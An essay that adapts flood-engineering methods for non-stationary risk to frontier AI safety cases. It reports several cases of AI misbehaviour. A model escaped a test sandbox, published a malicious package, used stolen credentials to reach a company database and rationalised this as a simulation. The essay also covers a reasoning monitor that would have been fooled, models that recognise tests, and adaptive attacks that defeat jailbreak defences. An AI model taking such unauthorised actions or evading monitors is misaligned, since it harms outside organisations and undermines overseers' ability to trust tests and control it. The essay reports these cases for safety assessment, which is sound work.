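# Building AI safety cases for deployment conditions that change

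## Background: safety cases, floods and the assumption of a constant world

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long written them for regulators. Since 2024, some artificial intelligence (AI) developers have also written safety cases, or similar documents, for their most capable models.

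The evidence in a safety case is collected at a particular time. A developer may test a model in March, but the people deciding whether to release it want to know how it will behave from April onwards, after users have found new ways of prompting it and other firms have connected it to new tools. How well the March tests predict that behaviour depends on how much has changed since then and whether anyone allowed for those changes.

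Water engineers have worked on the same problem for longer than AI developers have, so their methods are a sensible place to look for help. For decades they sized dams, levees and bridges assuming that past floods show the range of future ones. Changes in land use, and later in climate, undermined that assumption, and hydrologists have argued about what should replace it.

### What a safety case contains

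The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. Under that standard, a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and show that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case made for one use and setting therefore does not show that the system is safe for a different use or in a different setting.

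*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, and the top claim is that the system meets them. The arguments break that claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and keep dividing those until each is narrow enough to support with a piece of evidence, such as a test result, a survey of experts or a record of how staff handle incidents. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds: the system and its safeguards, who will have access and how, which later changes the case already allows for, and how long it is valid. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the top claim above and the evidence at the bottom.

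A safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable, and following every rule in a standard is not enough to show this. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides whether to go ahead.

A safety case's objectives include an acceptance threshold, which is the level of risk, or of a measurement standing in for risk, above which a system may not be deployed as it is. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) instead sets a threshold for the whole period of deployment, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as an illustration. Other industries commonly use two thresholds, and between them the operator must reduce the risk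 as far as is reasonably practicable. Nobody can directly measure a one-in-ten-million chance by testing a chatbot, so early AI thresholds tend to be stand-ins, such as scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer who relies on a stand-in must also argue that a model below the threshold score is below the acceptable level of risk.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a company that wants to offer a large language model to anyone with a free account, while a second AI system monitors the traffic and flags suspected abuse to staff. The top claim is that the model, used in this way, poses no unacceptable risk. To support it, the company argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it falls below the threshold for each of a list of dangerous abilities. The evidence includes expert advice on where to set those thresholds, the results of capability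 tests, a report from outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to the model's abilities. The company needs the forecast because the case allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software, as well as some further training. Once improvements use up that allowance, the company must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case this thin would be sound, but it has all the parts a real one needs, including an expiry condition.

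### From nuclear plants to AI models

Industries adopted safety cases after major accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, in which 72 people died. Regulation also changed, with regulators setting goals and leaving operators, who knew their own plant best, to show how they met them. Prescriptive rules risk lagging behind the technology in a fast-changing industry, so this approach suits AI rather well.

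Safety cases are widely used, but their record is less impressive. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 showed that a safety case can become paperwork that does little to improve safety. Habli and colleagues also report critics' complaint that there is a lack of robust evidence for safety cases as a form of regulation, and add that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible.

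Engineers had written safety cases for narrow AI systems, such as pedestrian-detection software, before Clymer and colleagues proposed them for advanced general-purpose models in March 2024. They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do great harm. For systems too complex for people to judge, the developer might have to use the fourth kind and rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. AISI began a research programme on safety cases the same year, but warned that nobody could yet build a full one for models much more advanced than those of the time.

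According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025. Such a policy applies across a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns a single system. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "safety case" and requires one before most outside releases of a model that has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. There are also reports on single models, such as Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

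Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of the form of a safety case, though it is not called one, with numbered claims and sub-claims and an overall assessment of risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the research group METR, examined part of it from outside the company in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had earlier assessed the risk from AI agents inside four companies over a single month in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has a looser form and gives an overview of the company's safeguards from training to deployment.

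### How engineers used past floods

Stationarity is the assumption that the probability distribution of a quantity does not change over time. The quantity itself may still vary a great deal, as when a river runs low for six years and floods in the seventh. Under stationarity, each year's highest flow is a new draw from the same distribution, so a long enough record of past highs is a fair guide to the next one. Hydrologists allow for seasonal changes, as long as the same pattern repeats every year.

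This leads to a design method in which engineers take the highest flow of each year from a river gauge, fit a curve to those flows, and use it to estimate the flow that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. They then design levees and bridges for that flow.

In the United States the curve has a standard form. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS) *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, the US Water Resources Council recommended in 1967 that engineers use the log-Pearson Type III distribution. Engineers fit this distribution, a bell curve that may lean to one side, to the logarithms of the peak flows. PeakFQ, the USGS program that does the fitting, estimates the flows for annual chances from 50% down to 0.2%. A flood with a 0.2% annual chance comes on average once in 500 years, which is far longer than any American gauge has run, so its estimated size depends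 on extending the curve well beyond the data.

USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* illustrates the size of the error. For the Big Piney River, hydrologists could say with 90% confidence only that the 1% flood lay between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second, or a river level of 20.6 to 22.85 feet. That range accounts for the limits of the record but not for the possibility that the river has changed.

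Engineers usually express the chance as a return period, the average time between events above a given size when conditions do not change. If p is the chance that an event exceeds that size in one year, the return period in years is T = 1/p. The 1% flood is therefore called the "100-year flood". As USGS explains, an event with a 1% annual chance should occur about 10,000 times in a million years, and two of those can fall in successive years. The name still leads people to think they are safe for a century after one occurs.

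A house has to stand for many years, so its owner needs the chance of at least one such flood in N years. The chance of getting through a single year without one is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent of each other, the chance of getting through N of them is that number raised to the power N, and the chance of at least one exceedance is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − 1/T)^N

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Over a century, it is about 63%. An engineer can also choose the tolerable chance and the number of years first, then work back to the flood level to design for, which is called the "design life level".

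The formula works only if p is the same in all N years. Suppose construction upstream has doubled the true annual chance of a flood to 2%, while the official map still gives 1%. The same house now has a 45% chance of flooding before the owner pays off the mortgage, but an engineer working from the old record would still estimate 26%.

### The argument of 2008

In February 2008, Milly and six co-authors declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead", by which they meant that engineers should no longer assume stationarity by default when they assess risks and plan water systems. The world was then spending more than $500 billion a year on those systems.

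Planners had long known that the assumption was not strictly true. Dams, drainage, channel works and new buildings alter a river's floods, and the climate also varies slowly through natural causes. Planners could correct for the works they knew about, and they judged the natural variations small enough to ignore. Milly and co-authors argued that this approach was no longer enough because human-caused warming was altering both the averages and the extremes of rainfall, evaporation and river flow. Warmer air holds and carries more water, which brings more rain, and possibly more floods, to places where moist air converges. Elsewhere, the dry subtropical zone appeared to be spreading towards the poles, and glaciers and snowpack that had stored water from season to season were shrinking.

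"Stationarity Is Dead" acknowledges that the defenders of stationarity had good reasons for their view. For a time, nobody could show that rivers had left their natural range, or at least the range that well-run reservoirs could handle. Engineers with short records already allowed for large errors, which also protected against small changes in climate. Climate projections also did not seem credible.

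Milly and co-authors argued that by 2008 these reasons no longer held. Climate models could now reproduce past changes in river flow, and natural variation alone was unlikely to explain the global pattern of trends at the gauges. Projections also showed runoff moving outside its historical range within the lifetime of major projects begun at that time. Milly and co-authors acknowledged that the evidence on floods was weaker, since attempts to detect a recent change in flood frequency worldwide had been equivocal. For floods they relied on studies of ancient rivers, which suggested that a small shift in the average climate can produce a large shift in the extremes. They did not expect the old conditions to return, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, and the Earth responds so slowly, that warming was very likely to continue even after deep cuts in emissions.

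They asked for models in which the distribution changes over time, with estimates of the uncertainty, to replace the assumption of stationarity. Engineers would combine gauge records and evidence from the distant past with projections from several climate models, each run under several scenarios. They could then weigh the costs, risks and benefits of a design much as they had learned to do with stationary records from the Harvard Water Program, a planning project of the 1960s. Engineers and managers would need training, and new findings would have to reach them quickly, because the knowledge would keep changing too.

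Milly and co-authors also made a more modest and perhaps more useful request for unbroken observation of rivers. They insisted that modelling could never replace such observation. While hydrologists believed that rivers behaved in a fairly constant way, they periodically moved their gauges to new sites to learn about more places. On a changing river, moving a gauge breaks the record that could reveal the change. Other hydrologists have since disputed how far engineers should go in abandoning stationarity.

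### What a flood record and a test result have in common

A flood record covers only past floods. To use it to make a claim about next year, an engineer must assume something about how conditions will change. For most of the history of flood design, engineers assumed stationarity, meaning that the probability of a flood of a given size stays the same from year to year. A developer who tests an AI model needs a similar assumption. The tests show what the model did on certain days, with the tools and prompts that the testers tried. To apply those results to later use, the developer must assume that any differences will be too small to matter.

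The comparison with floods is a proposal that no established method in AI safety relies on, but Clymer and colleagues do include the assumption of a constant world in their safety case templates. One step in an argument from inability is the claim that the model will still fail the test tasks even if it learns, or someone modifies it, during deployment. An argument from trustworthiness also needs the claim that good behaviour will persist. Extending the deployment requires a reassessment.

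More testing of the same kind does not show that conditions will stay the same. Under stationarity, every extra year of data narrows the estimate of the 100-year flood, and hydrologists relied on this. A developer who runs a test ten thousand times instead of a thousand learns more precisely how the model behaved in March, but not how it will behave with the users it has in June. Clymer and colleagues note that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, than the evaluators did.

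Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the problem starts earlier, with the habit of treating release as the point at which safety must be justified. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing before release is only one part of that process. Its safety case stays open until the engine goes out of service. They object that much of the writing on AI safety cases treats a system as safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. This criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who ask developers to keep updating the case after release, and to Clymer and colleagues, who want auditors to revoke approval when new evidence undermines the case.

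This criticism has more force against what developers have published. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide anything. They found no definition of severe harm, no full account of where inside Google the model would run, and no justified period of validity. For the time between tests, Google relied on the assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold in one round, models developed before the next round will not reach the dangerous level either. That is reasonable when the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is wide and the time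 between tests is short. Google now says it may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if progress narrows the gap.

Barrett and colleagues also worried about the direction of change. Some of the abilities that would let a model scheme, such as awareness of its own situation, also make it a better product, so the developer is working to strengthen abilities that must stay weak for the safety case to hold. Hydrologists do not have to plan for someone deliberately raising the river. The reviewers' remedy was to require a further sub-argument setting out what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

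## Listing what the safety case assumes will not change

The author of a safety case has to work out what it depends on before they can say what would invalidate it. The stated scope lists some of these conditions, but authors leave many others unwritten because they seem too obvious to mention. Habli and colleagues point out that recent work on safety cases for frontier AI covers a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting, which makes such conditions easy to miss.

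The following procedure is a proposal. An author goes through it once for every claim in the case.

1. Take a claim, starting with those that rest directly on evidence.
2. Write down the condition the claim needs. To find it, suppose that the evidence stays the same but the condition fails. If the claim no longer follows, the condition belongs on the list.
3. Name what could change the condition before the case expires.
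4. Name an observable sign of that change, and someone who is in a position to see it.

Buhl and colleagues' imaginary company offers a chatbot to anyone with a free account. It claims that the model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack, and cites low scores on a set of hacking tests. The claim depends on users equipping the model no better than the testers did, apart from improvements the company's forecast allowed for. A new tool for finding software flaws could break this condition. The company could detect this by repeating the tests with the best tools then available.

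A good sign that an assumption no longer holds appears before the harm does, so a count of successful attacks is a poor choice. The safety case author also has to check that somebody can see the sign, since a developer may not know what its customers have connected to the model. If nobody can, the author must either arrange for someone to collect the data or make a narrower claim.

The table applies the procedure to the same company, with illustrative entries.

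| Claim | Condition it needs | What could change the condition | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack | Users equip it no better than the forecast allowed | New tools, fine-tuning, better supporting software | Scores on the same tests with the best tools now available |
| The test results describe the model in use | The model and its safeguards stay as they were | An update, or learning during deployment | Changed answers to a fixed set of prompts |
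| Staff can review every flagged conversation | The amount and mix of use stay near the planned level | More users, or longer tasks without supervision | Flagged conversations per reviewer |
| The monitor catches most abuse | Attackers use methods like those the testers tried | Attackers study the monitor and share ways round it | Abuse that staff find by other routes |
| The model acts on safety problems it finds | It works alone | Customers combine it with other agents | Share of use that involves several agents |
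| A low test score means low ability | The tests are hard enough, and the model tries as hard in them as in use | Saturation, or a model that recognises tests | Scores near the maximum, or reasoning that mentions a test |
| Testing harms nobody outside the company | The test environment has no internet connection | A configuration error, or a new contractor | Network traffic leaving the test environment |
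| Users catch most of the model's mistakes | They check answers before acting on them | Growing trust in the model | Share of deliberately planted errors that users catch |

### Changes to the system

Developers normally stop training a model before they test it, then release it with the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights instead change whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give in. After thousands of conversations, the original tests of its refusals no longer describe how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

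Repeated testing might not solve this, because the assistant could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and re-evaluating it whenever it exceeds that limit, but acknowledges that nobody has a mature method for this. The coding assistant is hypothetical, and in January 2026 the Initiative said that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for frontier models.

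More ordinary changes already invalidate fixed evidence, according to *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), fresh data, combinations of models and wider access to tools. It also notes that many organisations build products on another company's model, which the supplier may update without notice, so the author of the safety case has no control over one of its most basic conditions. The author can at least send the model the same prompts every week and compare the answers.

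A system's behavior can change even when its model's weights are frozen, because the model may look up documents or notes on past conversations, and these can change. This kind of problem is easier to fix than one in the weights, since the company can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from a model's weights.

### More use, and different use

Even if a developer doesn't change a model, the total risk can rise because people use it more. If one task in a million ends in serious harm, ten million tasks will produce ten such cases on average, and 46 million will produce 46.

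Growth on that scale is realistic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written by Li for the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out long tasks. At 4.6-fold growth a year, that capacity doubled about every five and a half months. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same period, so a safety-case author who used it to measure growth would have underestimated the change.

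Capacity is only an upper limit on use, since some chips may stand idle, but surveys also suggest that use is growing. In *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, Edelman reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Use can grow much faster among the heaviest users. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. If that pace held, their use would be eight times the original estimate after three months.

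For the imaginary company, the condition about staff would probably fail first. If its reviewers can only just keep up with flagged conversations in March, and the number of flags doubles by September, they will leave half of those conversations unread, even if the monitor still flags the same proportion of abuse.

Longer tasks also expose behaviour that short tests miss. In one of the cyber tests described below, the model first found a real company's system at about its 1,816th action. A test that stopped after a hundred actions would have given no sign of what the model did after finding that system.

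### Attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. It is the company's fourth such report since March 2025 and describes how malicious use had changed since the earlier ones. Such reports help safety case authors keep a list of attack methods current. They cannot show how common the methods are, because a company can only describe the operations it found.

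Attackers also get better tools from elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best of these models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If a safety case covers a year, attackers might therefore gain access to an open model comparable to the closed one before the year ends. They could use the open model to look for weaknesses in the closed model's safeguards, or to do the parts of an attack that the closed model refuses.

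Epoch AI reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is somewhat reassuring, but three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies. The polls also measure harm, so they would reveal a problem only after people had been affected.

### Other AI agents

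Developers mostly test a model on its own, but customers increasingly run several copies as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on tasks in which safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice.

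In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With every model, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only one to five for two less capable models.

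The danger did not grow with ability on a second task, in which the agents built a system for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview lost three points, and the other models lost between 12 and 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams tested the finished software on real data less often, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. This resembles bystanders each leaving an emergency to somebody else. In a statistical analysis, these differences in behavior accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of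 the five models.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Judging from the transcripts, a safety-case author could also watch for whether any agent tests the assembled product. The study covers only Anthropic's models and uses goals that conflict by design, so its percentages may not carry over to other teams. But a claim based on tests of a single agent should list the agent working alone as a condition.

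### The tests themselves

A test becomes saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A developer arguing from inability may have used low scores on a fairly easy test to rule out a dangerous ability. Once its models pass that test, the developer cannot tell whether they have only just reached the worrying level or are far beyond it, and needs a harder test.

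Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) illustrates how quickly tests change. The company began its cyber tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges. It added more as models improved and new tests appeared, including some that require a model to find previously unknown software flaws. Replacing a test makes it harder to compare results over time. A developer can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while before dropping the old one.

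A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The results are then of little use to people deciding whether to release it, because they only show how it behaves under test. Evidence on this emerged in 2026, after some of Anthropic's tests turned out to be more realistic than intended.

### A condition that was false from the start

In each of these tests, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew this.

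Claude got into real organisations' systems in four incidents. Anthropic was most concerned by the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to reach the company's database.

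Nothing had changed to make the condition false, so a search for possible changes would not have found the problem. The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered the open connection only in late July. It began looking because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached before its first report had not noticed anything.

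Anthropic named several checks that could have exposed the error sooner, including two that are not difficult, testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran. An author should therefore record, for each condition in the table, who last confirmed it and how. For example, "we tried to reach an outside address on 3 March and could not" is a stronger entry than "the contractor's environment is isolated".

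In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, since Claude had been told that everything was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it also withdrew much of this explanation. Mythos 5 had kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers replayed the transcript with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, and says that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

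Isolation therefore masked an untested assumption that the model would behave acceptably if the isolation failed. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), supports this reading. The Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions, which checking the connection would not have prevented.

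Anthropic then built a simulated version of the hacking exercise to see how other models would behave. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, but only after stating that the environment was simulated.

Perhaps the newer models recognised a test and would have held back in a real system, or perhaps they convinced themselves that nothing was real, as Mythos 5 had done on the real internet. The experiment cannot show which, because the models were right that it was a simulation. Anthropic describes building tests that are representative of behaviour in use as an open research problem.

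The choice of sign also matters here. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A record of network traffic does not depend on the model's account of its actions.

### When the safety decision changes the risk

The changes discussed so far come from outside the safety case. Others arise because somebody has decided that a system is safe. Flood engineers call this the levee effect. A levee keeps out smaller floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people build there. When a flood overtops the levee, it destroys more than it would have before they built there.

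Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the pattern across the contiguous United States in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*. After new levees were built, the rate of urban expansion on the flood plains rose by 62%, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The levees may not have caused all of the difference, since authorities may build them where they already expect a town to grow. Whatever the cause, an estimate of future flood damage needs to include the extra buildings.

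New building behind a levee can cancel out the levee's benefit. Suppose a flood has a 2% chance each year of destroying property worth $100 million, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. A levee halves the chance to 1%. If people then build until the property is worth $250 million, the expected loss is $2.5 million a year, more than before the levee, even though the engineer's flood estimate was correct throughout.

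Approving an AI system could have a similar effect, because people may then rely on the system more and check it less. A May 2026 survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers. The survey covered AI use in general, not certified systems, so the link to safety cases is plausible but conjectural.

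Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 uses. People use it a million times a month and catch 90% of its 100 mistakes, leaving ten uncaught. After the company publishes a favourable safety case, use triples and people catch only half of the mistakes. Now 150 go uncaught every month, so the harm has grown fifteenfold even though the model's error rate still matches the one in the safety case.

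Attackers also respond deliberately, and a defence can help them. When a software company repairs a flaw, the repair reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who has not yet installed the repair remains exposed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

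Safeguards on AI models face the same difficulty. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Most of the defences had reportedly stopped almost every attack in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The earlier results may have been accurate for the attacks the defenders tried, but they were a poor guide to what would happen once someone had a reason to study the defence.

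A safety case should therefore report tests by attackers who know how the safeguard works and have time to adapt. Keeping the details secret may delay attackers, and there is a good argument for leaving the most sensitive ones out of a published case. But anyone with a free account can keep sending prompts and learn from what gets through.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of forecasts that alter what they forecast. It treats the data as depending on the prediction model in use, so retraining the model changes its data.

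A simple case shows how it works. Suppose a company forecasts f harmful incidents next month and hires reviewers to match. More reviewers prevent more incidents, so the actual number is

30 − 0.5f

If the company forecasts 10 incidents, it hires few reviewers and gets 25. It then forecasts 25, hires more reviewers and gets 17.5. Its next forecast of 17.5 leads to 21.25 incidents, and the forecasts and incident counts both gradually settle at 20.

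Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the prediction. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, and γ and β describe the shape of the function that scores the model's errors. With the usual squared error, γ/β equals one. In the example, each extra incident in the forecast prevents half an incident, so ε is 0.5 and the condition holds. If each extra forecast incident prevented one and a half, every correction would overshoot by more than the last.

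A forecast that has stopped changing is accurate, but the risk it describes may still be too high. If the company hired as though it expected 30 incidents, only 15 would occur, so the public would be safer even though the forecast was wrong.

The comparison with floods starts to fail here. A levee can push water onto the opposite bank, but it does not make the rain heavier, so engineers can largely estimate the flood from the river and the weather and treat the houses behind the levee as a separate question. AI developers often cannot make that separation, because their safeguards change what attackers try and their assurances change how people use the product.

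A low rate of misuse in a trial with selected customers is therefore not an estimate of the rate after a public launch. The author needs to estimate the risk that would exist if the decision-makers approved the system, and so needs to ask, for each row of the table, whether approving or publishing the case would change that condition. For the imaginary company, it would change at least the reviewers' workload, the attackers' methods and the users' habit of checking. A staged release can provide some evidence, since the company can watch how a few thousand users respond before it admits millions. It is less informative about attackers, who may not study a safeguard until the product is worth attacking.

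## Stating the acceptable risk for a dated period

After listing the conditions that may change, an author has to say how much risk is acceptable and for how long. Flood engineers traditionally expressed acceptable risk as an annual chance, without specifying a period. This was enough under stationarity, because a constant annual chance determines the chance over any longer period.

When a risk changes from year to year, an annual figure describes only the year it was calculated for. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding in each of the next 15 years, then a 2% chance in each of the 15 years after that because of construction upstream. Someone who owns the house for the first 15 years has a 14% chance of at least one flood. Someone who owns it for the second 15 years has a 26% chance, and the difference comes entirely from the dates.

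The formula for the chance of at least one flood in N years needs only one change, which is to give each year its own p:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

Here p₁ is the chance of a flood in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second, and so on. The formula gives about 36% for the house over all 30 years.

The multiplication assumes that floods in different years are independent. An author can drop that assumption by making each p a hazard rate, the probability of a defined failure in one unit of time given no earlier failure. Estimating the p's is harder than combining them and needs separate methods.

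### Four measures for one dike

Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, propose that engineers state the dates when a structure will be in service and the chance of failure between those dates. They point out that a flood level with a 100-year return period in the climate of 2015 might have a 90-year return period in 2065 and a 70-year return period in 2100. A structure planned for 2015 to 2064 therefore faces a different risk from one planned for 2065 to 2114, although both last 50 years.

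Their main example is an imaginary dike. The highest water level of each year follows a generalised extreme value distribution, a standard family of curves for yearly maxima. The chance that the water stays below x metres throughout year t is

G_t(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ_t)/σ_t]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ_t is roughly the size of a typical yearly maximum, the scale σ_t measures how much the maxima vary, and the shape ξ governs how often very extreme ones occur. Location and scale both start at 1 in 2015 and increase by 0.002 a year, as they might if the average water level rose and the weather became more variable. The shape stays at 0.1.

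Suppose the builders will accept a 5% chance that the water overtops the dike at least once between 2015 and 2064. The engineer finds the height x at which the product of the 50 yearly values of G_t(x) is 95%. That height, 11.5 metres, is the design life level.

An engineer who assumed that conditions would stay as they were in 2015 would build the dike to 10.9 metres, 60 centimetres lower. By the same formula, the lower dike's actual chance of flooding by 2064 is about 6.5%. The error is fairly small because the trend is slow. The dates matter somewhat more. If the 11.5-metre dike served from 2065 to 2114 instead, its chance of flooding would be nearly 8%, and the builders would have to raise it to 12.6 metres to bring that back to 5%.

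Engineers have proposed other ways to adapt the return period to a changing climate. One is to use the expected number of events, which is the sum of the yearly probabilities. Rootzén and Katz report that Laurent and Parey did this in 2007 for temperatures in France. They defined the 100-year temperature for 2001 to 2100 as the level that temperatures should reach once, on average, during that century.

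Setting the expected number of events at one also fixes the chance of failure. When p is small, 1 − p is close to e^(−p), so the product of all the (1 − p) terms is close to e raised to minus the sum of the p's. If that sum is one, the chance of a century with no events is about e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance of at least one event is about 63%, which would be unacceptable for a dike protecting a city.

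The problem is the choice of one as the expected number of events. An engineer could just as well set it at 0.05, which gives a 4.9% chance of at least one event. Expected numbers are useful when every event adds to the damage, as with minor floods or small frauds, but less useful for a catastrophe, where people mainly want to avoid even one.

The expected waiting time until the first event is a worse choice. For the 11.5-metre dike, it is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely but 788 years if the trend stops in 2064, even though the chance of flooding during the design life is 5% in both cases. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier, 2025) sets out the waiting-time formula for a changing risk. The two results differ because this formula covers every future year, so an engineer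 who uses it has to guess what will happen centuries after the dike has gone.

Waiting times are also easy to misread in the same way as the name "100-year flood", as Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes*.

The remaining measure is a cap on the risk in the worst single year, which Rootzén and Katz call the minimax design life level. To keep the chance of flooding at or below 0.1% in every year from 2015 to 2064, the dike must be 12.0 metres high. In this example the risk is highest in 2064, so the cap protects people living behind the dike then as well as those who lived there at the start. But a yearly cap alone does not limit the total risk over many years. A structure with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 4.9% chance of failing at least once in 50 years and an 18% chance in 200.

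If engineers can give only one number, Rootzén and Katz prefer the chance of failure during the design life. They suggest adding a plot of the chance in each year, which shows how the risk changes. For example, from temperature records in Fort Collins, Colorado, they estimated a 10% chance that at least one winter between 2021 and 2100 would stay above 24°F throughout. The chance for a single winter rose from negligible in 2021 to 2.1% in 2100, so the average over the 80 years is too high for the start of the period and too low for the end.

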